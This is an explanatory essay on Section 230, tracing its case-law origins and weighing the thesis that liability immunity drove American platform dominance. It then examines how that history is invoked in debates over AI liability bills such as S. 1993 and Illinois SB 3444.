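# The Section 230 innovation thesis and its use in AI liability debates

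## What is Section 230, and why is it credited with American success online?

Section 230 is a provision of American federal law, passed in 1996, that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the author but generally cannot sue Facebook. Some legal scholars credit the provision with the rise of the American internet industry. They argue that companies such as Facebook, YouTube and Yelp had little to fear from suits over their users' words, so investors funded them, they grew fast, and they came to dominate the world market. This claim, known as the innovation thesis, now comes up regularly in debates over who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Some people cite it as a reason to protect AI developers from lawsuits, while others cite the same history as a warning.

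### The problem of 1995

American defamation law treats publishers and distributors of other people's words differently. A publisher, such as a newspaper, can be liable for a libel even if it did not know the passage was defamatory. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know, since booksellers are not expected to read every book they stock. In the early 1990s, courts had to decide which category online services belonged to. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation's online Bulletin, traces the statute to two cases in which courts reached different answers.

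In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a media company sued CompuServe, one of the main early online services, over allegedly defamatory material in a forum CompuServe hosted. CompuServe did not review the forum's content before publication. The court compared CompuServe to a public library or newsstand, treated it as a distributor, and held that it was not liable for material it had not known about.

Four years later, in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy, a New York trial court reached the opposite conclusion. Stratton Oakmont, the securities firm of Jordan Belfort, who had not yet been disgraced, sued over comments on Prodigy's "Money Talk" message board. The court classed Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated the board and had advertised itself as a service that exercised editorial control. According to the law professor Anupam Chander's *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the firm first claimed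 $200 million but later dropped the suit in return for an apology.

Together, the two cases created a perverse incentive. A service that ignored its users' posts was treated like a bookshop, while one that removed some bad posts was liable, like a newspaper, for every one it missed. The Stratton Oakmont judge saw this but thought the market would reward a moderated service enough to cover the added risk. Chander doubts it, because screening for dirty words is fairly cheap but checking the factual claims in thousands of posts is not, and a service that tried might cost more than its customers would pay. The Stratton Oakmont decision came from a single state trial court, but it made national news, and the alarmed industry turned to Congress.

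### What the statute does

Two members of the House of Representatives, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 because they wanted online services to moderate voluntarily. The Senate preferred a bill by James Exon, the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. For reasons that remain unclear, a conference committee of the two chambers put both into one law. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency rules as a violation of free speech, but Section 230 remained in force.

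Under Section 230's central sentence, which is 26 words long, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone who creates or develops material, in whole or in part. A service therefore has no protection for what it makes or helps to make, which is why lawyers dispute whether the statute covers the output of an AI model at all. Courts apply the 26-word sentence to each claim separately. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, restated the usual test: the defendant must be an online service (or a user of one), the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else.

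A separate clause protects moderation by barring civil liability when a service, in good faith, restricts access to material it considers objectionable, or gives others the tools to do so. Together, the two clauses cover what a service leaves up and what it takes down. Congress put them under a heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking, but, as Chander points out, the main protection does not depend on any good deed, so even a service that never moderates receives it.

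Section 230 has few exceptions, which the Ninth Circuit lists in *California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The section does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, or communications privacy law. It also does not block state prosecutions for sex trafficking, or federal civil suits over sex trafficking if the conduct behind the claim amounts to the federal crime. States can enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but it preempts state laws that are not.

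The text of Section 230 plainly overturned Stratton Oakmont, but a court could still have read it as turning online services from publishers into distributors, who are liable once they have been told about a libel. Zeran v. America Online (1997) ruled out that reading. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an unknown person posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that mocked the attack, and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats. He told AOL about the posts, then sued it for being slow to remove them and for failing to stop new ones. Because AOL had been told about the posts, his suit was a clear example of a distributor claim.

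The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and its neighbors, held that Section 230 barred the claim anyway. It reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would risk a lawsuit by leaving a post up but not by deleting it, so it would delete whatever anyone complained about, "whether the contents were defamatory or not". Other courts followed, so the United States had no notice-and-takedown system for defamation, under which a service keeps its protection only if it removes unlawful material once told of it.

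Cox and Wyden have both said that Zeran was right. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* questions whether this settles what Congress meant, and its evidence is fairly strong, since the conference report gave the section half a page, all of it about protecting services that restrict objectionable material. The dispute continues. In Calise v. Meta (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel remarked that the section was meant to bring traditional distributor immunity online. The law professor Eric Goldman called that idea "a bogus meme that will never die" in a post on his blog, *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*. For most of the statute's life, though, courts have generally followed Zeran's reading.

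Section 230 can leave people harmed online without a practical remedy. In Carafano v. Metrosplash (2003), an unknown person posted a false profile of the actress Christianne Carafano on a dating site. The profile led readers to her home address and telephone number, and she received threats. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site, even though the site's own questionnaire had shaped the profile. Carafano could still sue the impostor, but she did not know who the impostor was. Chander lists many more cases in which the defense succeeded, including a 2008 case against MySpace over the sexual assault of a fourteen-year-old girl by a man she met through the service. He also cites a comparison with print. In 1992 a court held Soldier of Fortune magazine liable for millions of dollars over an advertisement that led to a contract killing, whereas an online newspaper with the same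 advertisement would probably have owed nothing.

### From immunity to dominance

Chander argues that Silicon Valley's internet services beat those of other rich countries because American legislators and judges rewrote the rules in the 1990s to suit internet companies, while the law in those other countries was stricter. He accepts that the usual explanations, which are Silicon Valley's universities, its venture capital, and the ease with which Californian engineers change jobs, help to explain why the industry flourished there and not around Boston. But they do not explain why it beat its foreign competitors.

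The argument is that Section 230 leads courts to dismiss suits over user posts early, so a platform can expect small legal bills however many users it has. On this account, investors who would otherwise worry about losing their stake to plaintiffs are willing to fund it. The company grows quickly at home, then expands abroad with a proven service and a large user base.

The first two links matter to this kind of business because its legal costs can grow faster than its revenue. Suppose a platform faces N suits a year, each suit costs c to defend, and the platform loses each with probability p and then owes damages D. Its expected annual legal cost is N × (c + p × D). N rises with the number of users, and a young platform gains users long before it earns much revenue. Section 230 pushes p close to zero for claims about user posts, and early dismissal reduces c. Without early dismissal, defense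 costs alone could bankrupt a company with millions of users and no profits, even if it won every suit.

Chander illustrates the point with a scene in a venture capital firm's boardroom around 2005. A start-up less than a year old has millions of users, who share text, photos and videos and repost what their friends have shared. It is losing money and needs cash to survive. If plaintiffs can accuse it of abetting copyright infringement on a huge scale, or if it must police posts as a publishing house would, damages and legal fees might consume a hundred-million-dollar investment. A court might also order more human monitoring than any likely revenue would cover. Because of the reforms of the 1990s, Chander writes, American start-ups "did not fear a mortal legal blow", and more of them crossed the "valley of death" between a promising idea and a working business.

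The scene is invented, although a news story about the image-sharing site Pinterest inspired it. It illustrates how the mechanism would work but is not evidence that particular investors reasoned this way. Section 230 also covers only one of the two risks in the scene, because copyright falls under the intellectual property exception. The start-up's protection against copyright claims came from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which, unlike Section 230, uses notice and takedown. Chander develops the last step of the argument, expansion abroad, the least. In a footnote, he leaves the story of how the firms used their liberal home base "to conquer the world" to a later paper.

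The thesis has two versions, and people who cite it often shift between them. The narrow version credits Section 230 alone. Jeff Kosseff, a scholar of cybersecurity law, gave it its slogan with his 2019 book *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. According to The Washington Post's *Business bookshelf* (2019), Kosseff argues that companies built on user content would not have prospered, and might never have existed, if they had feared a lawsuit every time someone posted something defamatory. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in its notice of the book that without the 26 words, platforms would either have suppressed any speech that might bring legal trouble or have given up moderating, which would probably have made them unusable.

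Kosseff's position is more moderate than his title suggests. The Washington Post reports that he thinks Congress could adjust the law in places but considers outright repeal overkill. A good part of his case is that the user-generated internet gives oppressed groups a voice and a means of organizing, and his example is the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment. One could accept all of this and still doubt that Section 230 explains why the big platforms are American.

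Chander's version is broader and came five years earlier. He credits the combination of limits on intermediary liability (a service's responsibility for wrongs that its users commit), copyright rules and weak American privacy law. Congress, the courts and the Clinton administration contributed to this without a plan. The administration advocated self-regulation but at first leaned toward copyright owners, until Congress overrode it. The courts, in turn, stopped Congress from censoring indecency. Chander calls the result a "cobbled industrial policy, halting and inconsistent", but one that still produced laws strongly favoring internet companies.

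He argues that American authorities acted deliberately, both in cutting the legal risks these companies faced and in declining to regulate the new risks they created. This is his answer to the objection that his argument is trivial because any business depends on the law not forbidding it. He also says he has not found the "DNA for economic development", and that what works in one country may fail in another. Google, one of the main beneficiaries of the laws he discusses, helped fund the research, as the article's acknowledgments disclose.

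Retellings of Chander's argument most often leave out his concern for the people harmed. He borrows from the historian Morton Horwitz, who argued that nineteenth-century American courts bent liability rules in favor of industry, a hidden subsidy borne by the least fortunate. Chander sees the internet laws in the same light. When a rule spares a platform liability for a harm, people like Zeran and Carafano still bear that harm. Chander celebrates the innovation but insists on counting these harms, and he warns that if the industry ignores them, the public may move from "wow" to "yuck".

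### How far the immunity reaches now

California v. Meta weakened early dismissal, the first link in the chain, on August 10, 2026. The case is one of thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior and fail to protect adolescents. Meta had invoked Section 230 in asking the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to dismiss claims by states, school districts and others. She narrowed the claims but let much of the case continue, and Meta appealed immediately. A party must normally wait for the final judgment before appealing, but a narrow exception covers rights that a trial would itself destroy, such as a government official's immunity from being sued.

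The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit", and that an appeal after trial can protect such a defense well enough. Meta relied on the statute's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, but the court read this as ordinary preemption. It added that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to spare someone a trial, and pointed to an antitrust statute that grants a right "not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial", wording that Section 230 lacks.

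Supporters of the statute criticized the ruling. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), argues that the law's whole benefit is getting rid of bad cases early. He quotes an earlier Ninth Circuit opinion in which the court feared that websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Sophia Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Meta can afford long lawsuits but smaller services cannot and will take down users' speech instead.

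Their worry about c in the arithmetic above is reasonable, but the ruling is narrower than the reaction to it. Trial judges can still dismiss a suit at the outset under Section 230. A defendant who loses that motion can still ask permission to appeal early, but has no right to an immediate appeal. By the Ninth Circuit's account, only one other federal appeals court had squarely decided the question, the Tenth Circuit in 2016, and it reached the same answer. Investors in 2005 were probably not counting on a right that no appeals court had squarely recognized.

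The states' trial went ahead and ended sixteen days after the ruling. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay that sum and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* gives $17.1 billion and 29 states, and reports that the judge approved the deal. The deal settles only the states' claims. Meta can still raise Section 230 on appeal after a final judgment in the suits by school districts, local governments and individuals.

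In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent toward a young woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. These sums are trivial for the companies, but the legal theory matters because her lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay, not the content of the videos and posts. Meta replied that her addiction was to third-party content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

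Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected that argument on June 9, when she refused a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she did so because Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and the court had repeatedly instructed the jury not to consider content. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, and the verdict could influence thousands of similar suits, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Goldman says in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that if plaintiffs can get around the statute by attacking the design of a service, they will always do so, leaving Section 230 "essentially eviscerated".

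That has not happened yet, at least in the federal courts of the West. The Ninth Circuit has since upheld the dismissal of a Canadian news site's suit over its canceled Facebook account, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports. On November 3, 2026, it decided Doe v. Facebook, in which a woman sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram. The decision is unpublished and so sets no precedent, but it illustrates which claims Section 230 bars and which it allows. Section 230 barred her claims that Meta failed to keep traffickers off the service and that its recommendation algorithms connected them with vulnerable people. It also barred two claims framed as product liability, over the lack of age and identity checks and the lack of warnings. Her claim that Instagram had no adequate tool for reporting trafficking survived, because Meta could improve such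 a tool without necessarily having to monitor what users post. The Ninth Circuit sent that claim back to the trial judge, who can now consider whether California law recognizes it.

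## Did the immunity cause American dominance?

The innovation thesis is true only if American platforms would have done markedly worse under the liability rules their foreign rivals faced. No one can test this directly, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from comparing countries that differ in much besides liability law. Such a comparison supports the thesis only if foreign law cost platforms more than American law did, and if no other difference between the countries explains the result equally well.

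### What stricter law cost

In 2000 the European Union adopted the E-Commerce Directive, which protects services that host other people's material and rules out any general duty to monitor it. A host keeps this protection only if it acts once it knows that material is unlawful, whether the wrong is defamation, copyright infringement or anything else. Chander finds other weaknesses in the protection. The directive sets out no complaints procedure, so a host cannot be sure when the law treats it as knowing about unlawful material. Member states may impose "duties of care" to detect and prevent certain illegal activities. Search engines get no protection unless a member state adds it, and courts can issue injunctions more freely than in the United States.

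The law professor Anu Bradford says instead, in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), that the directive "closely resembles" Section 230. The text of the two laws better supports Chander's view. Kenneth Zeran, who complained to AOL and then lost in court, would have had a much stronger case under a rule that ends a company's protection once it has been notified.

Bradford also argues from timing. Europe regulated the digital economy only lightly before 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation of Google, yet it produced no equivalent of Google around 1998 or of Facebook around 2004. This is evidence against blaming Europe's lag on its recent laws. It counts less against Chander's argument, because the directive did not exist when Google was founded, and rules that look light today could still have been heavier than the American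 ones.

Korean platforms faced more risk. In 2009 the Korean Supreme Court held four web portals liable for defamation of a person named Kim on their sites. It upheld awards of 10 million won against Naver, 8 million against SK Communications, 7 million against Daum and 5 million against Yahoo Korea. The court said a portal must delete slanderous posts or block searches for them, even if the victim has not asked. This duty arises when the defamation is apparent and the portal knows of it, or knows facts that make it obvious.

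A 2001 Japanese law exposes a service to damages if it knew of a violation or had reasonable grounds to know. In 2002, a court took the same approach to 2Channel, a popular bulletin board that had refused to remove posts from a thread titled "Corrupt Animal Hospital". The court ordered the site to pay 4 million yen (about $40,000, according to Chander).

The four Korean awards total only about $20,000. It would take more than ten thousand awards like the one against Naver to use up the hundred-million-dollar investment in Chander's boardroom scene. He replies that such awards could accumulate, and 2Channel's history suggests that they can. Its founder, Hiroyuki Nishimura, faced judgments worth millions of dollars, even though he paid a company in Palo Alto $20,000 a month to host the site. He sold it to a Singaporean company in 2009. Chander thinks the legal risk may have made it hard to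 raise money for expansion abroad, but he cites no investor who turned Nishimura down. The site had 500 million page views a month, so the lawsuits had not kept it small at home. A Japanese-language bulletin board would also have been hard to export even without them.

Chander also argues that damages are the wrong measure, because a single injunction could force a platform into a redesign that made it unprofitable. Investors have more reason to fear this than damages, since it threatens the whole business. But none of the Korean and Japanese defamation cases he describes ended that way.

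In the registration statement for its 2012 share offering, Facebook did warn investors that the risk of claims "is enhanced in certain jurisdictions outside the United States", where its protection was weaker or unclear. But companies list even remote risks in such documents, partly because investors can sue over an omission. Facebook was also ahead of its competitors in some of those jurisdictions. In mid-2011 it had 44.3 percent of the German market, while its largest local competitor had 9.5 percent. If German liability law was a handicap, it applied to Facebook too, at least for its German users. The thesis could still be true of the early years, if Section 230 protected Facebook while it was small and mostly American, and Facebook could afford the lawyers by the time it faced stricter law.

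Chander's neatest comparison involves one company, eBay, which famous brands sued on similar facts in the United States and Europe. In Tiffany v. eBay (2010), the American appeals court largely sided with eBay. In L'Oréal v. eBay (2011), the European Court of Justice held that eBay would lose the directive's protection if it had played an active role that gave it knowledge or control of the offers, and sent the case back to a national court. The law firm Latham & Watkins told its clients that sites like eBay would have to police themselves more.

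The contrast is real, but both cases concern trademarks, which Section 230 excludes. eBay won in the United States under ordinary trademark law. The cases therefore support Chander's broad version of the thesis but not the narrow one.

The same is true of Chander's most alarming examples, which concern copyright. Japanese police arrested Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, in 2004 for distributing a file-sharing program he had written, and Japan's Supreme Court cleared him only in 2011. An arrest like his would frighten an investor far more than a 4 million yen award, but Section 230 would not have helped him. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan until a change in copyright law took effect in 2010. David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, said Google's founders had told his government that they could not have started the company in Britain because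 of copyright law, though Chander notes that the story is disputed.

### Platforms that grew without Section 230

Several countries with stricter law produced large platforms. In Korea, Cyworld launched in 1999 and Naver became one of the main portals. Mixi launched in Japan in February 2004, the same month as Facebook, and Germany's StudiVZ had 17 million users in 2010. Chander raises this objection himself and gives two answers. First, he argues that American platforms can give local ones some protection, because an authority that challenges a local service also implicitly threatens Facebook and Google. Second, he argues that legal risk made it harder for local platforms to raise money and try new features, so they struggled to expand and then declined at home. StudiVZ lost a million users between 2010 and 2011.

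The first answer cannot explain how these companies got started. Cyworld launched five years before Facebook, and Mixi launched the same year as Facebook, so neither had an established Facebook to shelter behind. Chander claims only that the shelter exists now that the American firms are well established.

The second answer fits what happened to StudiVZ, but his main example of a feature that a European network might not have dared to launch is Facebook's News Feed, which in 2006 began showing users' activity to all their friends without first asking permission. The obstacle in Europe would have been the consent rule in privacy law, not liability for what users post. StudiVZ's decline also fits another explanation, that Germans moved to the network where more of their friends were.

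China has the largest platforms outside the United States, and it is a difficult case for both sides. Bradford writes that, until recently, Chinese regulation resembled America's in leaving technology companies largely free to grow. Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba, has said that the lack of early internet regulation allowed his company to thrive. But Chinese law was never permissive about users' posts. Since 2000, regulations have required online services to delete banned material and report it to the authorities, and services that don't can lose their licenses. A tort statute in force since 2010 also makes a service liable for harm that continues after the victim has complained.

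Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba became giants without such an immunity. This counts against Kosseff's stronger claim, that companies built on user content might never have existed without it. Their success is weak evidence about international competition, because the Chinese government blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009. A platform with a huge home market and no foreign rivals can bear legal costs that would ruin it in open competition.

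### Other explanations for the American lead

Bradford traces Europe's lag mainly to a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws that deter risk-taking, and the lack of an immigration policy that attracts foreign talent. The United States has an advantage in all four areas.

An American start-up can reach hundreds of millions of people in one language before it deals with a foreign legal system. The EU has 24 official languages and 27 member states, which often apply even common rules differently. Patrick Borre, a co-founder of the ticketing platform Billetto, complained that a company in Denmark has a home market half the size of London. In 2015, only 4 percent of the digital services Europeans consumed came from a seller in another EU country. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice president of the European Commission, said one reason Europe has no Facebook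 is that it lacks a full single market. The problem is probably worse for social networks than for most businesses, since a post in Danish is of little use to a reader in Spain.

European start-ups have also relied on banks, which are more cautious than venture capitalists. The start-ups can often raise money in the first rounds, but by the fourth and fifth, European venture funding as a proportion of American funding falls by about half. Platforms with many users and little revenue depend on these later rounds.

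A shortage of late-stage capital across a whole continent is a problem for Chander's view that venture capital cannot explain the American lead over other countries. He could reply that if investors funded platforms because Section 230 limited their losses, as his own account holds, then the law produced some of America's venture capital, and that portion is not a rival explanation for American success.

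If Section 230 had set America apart, the American lead should be large in services built on users' posts and small in businesses the law does not help. Bradford's figures show a lead almost everywhere, so its causes are probably broad too. The ten largest corporate investors in quantum computing are American or Chinese. American companies invest six times as much in AI as European ones do, although AI developers have never had a settled immunity. Apple and Microsoft grew mainly by selling devices and software.

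However, the gap between the United States and Europe looks wider for platforms than for technology companies in general. The United States accounts for 73 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and Europe for less than 4 percent. A Forbes list of the twenty largest technology companies includes eleven from the United States and three from the EU. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the first are shares of market value and the second are counts of companies, but they are consistent with a cause specific to platforms.

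Section 230 could have caused American dominance, and so could network effects. A social network or marketplace becomes more useful as more people join, so a small early lead tends to grow until rivals cannot catch up. That lead might come from friendlier law, or just as easily from a bigger home market, more patient investors or luck. Network effects therefore make the thesis more plausible, because they let a small legal advantage have large results. They also make it harder to test, because any other small advantage would have the same effect.

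Bradford's critique has weaknesses too. Her detailed chapters cover privacy, antitrust and AI law, but she gives platform liability only a few lines. She accepts that the relative weight of her four factors is hard to measure. She also reports evidence that regulation can hurt, including a 2022 study that found many apps left Google's app store after the EU's data protection law took effect.

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, takes a middle position. Its *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) attributes Europe's weakness to fragmented and sometimes low-quality regulation as well as to the incomplete single market, and its *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) warns that excessively strict rules can deter investment or drive firms out. One can therefore accept most of Bradford's explanation and still think that liability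 law made some difference, though how much is an open question.

### Attempts to measure the effect

Most of the dollar figures in circulation come from the industry. In 2017 NERA Economic Consulting produced an estimate for the Internet Association, a lobby group for internet companies. *Economic Value of Internet Intermediaries and the Role of Liability Protections* estimates that 4.25 million jobs and nearly half a trillion dollars of output would be lost over ten years if platforms' legal protections were reduced. NERA used consumer surveys and economic analysis. According to the Internet Association's *Eliminating Internet Safe Harbors Hurts US Economy*, NERA applied a 10 percent fall in revenue to the entire internet sector, of which search engines and cloud services make up only 18 percent.

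The result depends heavily on that step because other internet businesses may be much more or less exposed to lawsuits. The ten-year job figure is just the annual figure of 425,000 multiplied by ten, so it counts the same missing jobs repeatedly unless each year's losses are new. NERA also considered Section 230 together with the copyright safe harbor, so its estimate doesn't isolate the effect of Section 230.

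The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, predicts that repeal would lead to 1.1 million lawsuits a year, which would cost about $110 billion at a little over $100,000 each in legal fees. The number of lawsuits and the fees for each are estimates of N and c in the formula for a platform's legal costs, and the total is no more reliable than the guess at N. CCIA also expects investors to lose at least $2.2 trillion. Even if these forecasts are right, they are for companies that built themselves around the immunity. Those companies would have developed differently without it, so the cost of repeal now is a poor guide to what the law contributed in 1996 or 2004.

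The Copia Institute, a think tank founded by Mike Masnick, published *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (2020) with NetChoice, a trade association. The report estimates that Section 230 probably led to two to three times as much investment in American platforms as the EU's more limited protection would have. It also reports that American platforms were five times as likely to raise more than $10 million in venture capital. But as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The NTIA and Section 230* points out, the study does not control for other factors. American start-ups of all kinds find it easier to raise large sums, so these ratios are correlations that Bradford's account would predict equally well.

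The report also compares American digital music companies with American social media and cloud companies, which at least keeps the country constant. Unlike social networks, however, music companies have to deal with record labels, and their main legal risk is copyright.

Project DISCO, a blog that CCIA runs, reports a poll in which 71 percent of the investors surveyed said they would be uncomfortable investing in platforms if the protections were weaker. This is more direct evidence of investors' motives, and it fits Chander's account. But investors risk nothing by saying this in a survey, and the poll doesn't measure how many deals would have failed.

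A 2011 study by Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, came closer to an experiment. The study, which CCIA funded, compared venture investment in cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after a 2008 ruling by a federal appeals court. The court held that Cablevision's remote video recorder did not infringe copyright, which reduced the legal risk of storing customers' files in the cloud. Lerner estimated that the ruling brought American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over about two and a half years. He measured the change in the gap between the two regions, so any constant American advantage in capital or language does not affect the estimate. However, the financial crisis reached its worst point weeks after the ruling and may have affected the two regions differently. The study supports the idea that investors respond to legal risk, but it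 examined only copyright risk.

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed Section 230 immunity for some claims over sex trafficking. Within days Craigslist closed its personal ads section, most of which was lawful, because it did not want to risk the rest of its business. The closure is good evidence that a platform will drop a service when it loses protection. But FOSTA affected a narrow set of claims and came long after the leading platforms had won their markets, so it is weak evidence about whether the immunity caused American dominance.

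The most careful work on liability and innovation concerns medicine. Around 1990, patients whose jaw implants had failed sued the suppliers of the raw materials, including DuPont. Large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers, and the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting in implants fell by about a third relative to other medical technologies. The suppliers earned little from implants and faced enormous claims. A young platform is in a similar position, because it earns little from each post and could be sued over any of them.

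Yet in an earlier study of American states, Galasso and Luo found that laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with fewer medical device patents on average. Doctors who fear lawsuits have a reason to buy safer devices, so reducing that fear removes some of the demand. A similar effect is possible online, where a platform with no liability for users' posts has less reason to pay for better tools to detect abuse.

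## How is the history of Section 230 used in arguments over AI liability?

People who cite the internet's history in debates about AI make three different requests. Some want courts to remain free to apply Section 230 to what AI models produce, some want a new liability shield for AI developers, and some want federal law to override state AI laws because they credit light regulation for the early internet's success. The same people often make more than one of these requests, but the requests would affect injured people very differently. A liability shield can leave an accident victim with nobody to sue who is able to pay, while overriding a state rule about publishing summaries of training data would not cause any victim to lose a lawsuit.

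### Applying Section 230 to AI output

In 2023 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993). According to Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI*, the bill would strip AI companies of immunity in civil claims and criminal prosecutions that involve the use or provision of generative AI. Hawley told Axios that "we can't make the same mistakes" with generative AI as with Big Tech. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the existing law does not cover AI output.

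The most direct use of the innovation thesis against the bill came from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Its paper *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, by Adam Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann, claims that Section 230 has probably produced more economic growth than any other provision Congress has enacted in recent decades. They point out that in 2021 the American digital economy provided 8 million jobs and 10.3 percent of GDP, and that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American. They warn that the bill would stall this "engine of success" while China and other countries are trying to catch up. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and 01.AI had each released a powerful open model the week before.

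The figures measure the size of the digital economy, not how much Section 230 added to it. The point about China also fits the thesis poorly, since DeepSeek, like the big Chinese platforms before it, succeeded without Section 230.

Thierer and Weissmann also make a more practical argument. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to assume that the actor Tony Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason. The chatbot does so but adds disclaimers, which the user removes before publishing the rest as fact. Thierer and Weissmann say the bill would make OpenAI liable for a libel that the user forced its model to assemble, and that AI companies "could not operate at all" on those terms.

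But the part of the bill they quote only removes a defense. Danza would still have to prove that OpenAI had defamed him, which would be hard if the user had deleted the disclaimers. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) describes a real case in which ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230. The company still had to pay its lawyers, and that cost is the better reason to worry about losing the immunity.

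Five days after the commentary appeared, the R Street Institute (2023) joined nine other organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in a letter to the Senate's leaders. They mainly object that the bill is too broad. It would apply whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision" of generative AI, and it defines generative AI loosely enough to include autocomplete. A social network that offered predictive text, or moderated posts with an AI tool, could therefore lose its protection for posts that users had written entirely themselves. The bill also removes immunity only from services, so a user who tricked a chatbot into writing a libel might keep immunity for reposting it while the developer faced a suit.

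These are good objections to S. 1993, but a bill limited to material that the AI system itself produced would answer most of them. The signatories acknowledge that even supporters of Section 230 disagree about whether it covers AI output, and they want Congress to leave the question open. They are not asking Congress to immunize AI developers. The letter mentions American competitiveness only briefly, at the end.

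Congress did not pass the bill. In 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason discussed it in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, which warns that a blanket exclusion "could stymie innovation" because some companies, especially smaller ones, would decide the legal risk was too great. This claim is more modest than R Street's. Reason accepts that Section 230 may not protect AI developers in most cases and wants courts to work out the details.

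The magazine also interviewed the law professor Jess Miers, who had argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT. She now says that developers at least partly create what their chatbots write, and that the statute therefore doesn't protect them. She expects generative AI will eventually need "a new kind of immunity" made to fit its mixed authorship.

### A new shield for AI developers

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham proposed a similar shield, though for catastrophes rather than speech. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would protect developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. These developers would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly.

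A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

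To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its safety tests at release. It could have skipped both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by letting a federal agency test its models or by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI. The act would have lapsed if the federal government had adopted overlapping requirements.

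Oddly, the thresholds in SB 3444 can protect a developer from liability for a larger disaster but not a smaller one. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon. If the weapon kills 99 people, injures nobody else and does little damage to property, the families can sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law. If it kills 100, the bill bars their claims, provided the developer has published its documents. The families could still sue the terrorist, who probably couldn't compensate them.

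OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team warned in testimony that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" would cause friction without improving safety much (PPC Land, 2026). In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a spokesperson says the company hopes state laws will inform a national framework that helps the United States "to lead". Neither statement cites Section 230. Both share the thesis's premise that legal risk at home could make America lose its lead, but states could have consistent rules without a liability shield. Illinois, for example, could have copied the safety rules of California or New York without changing negligence law.

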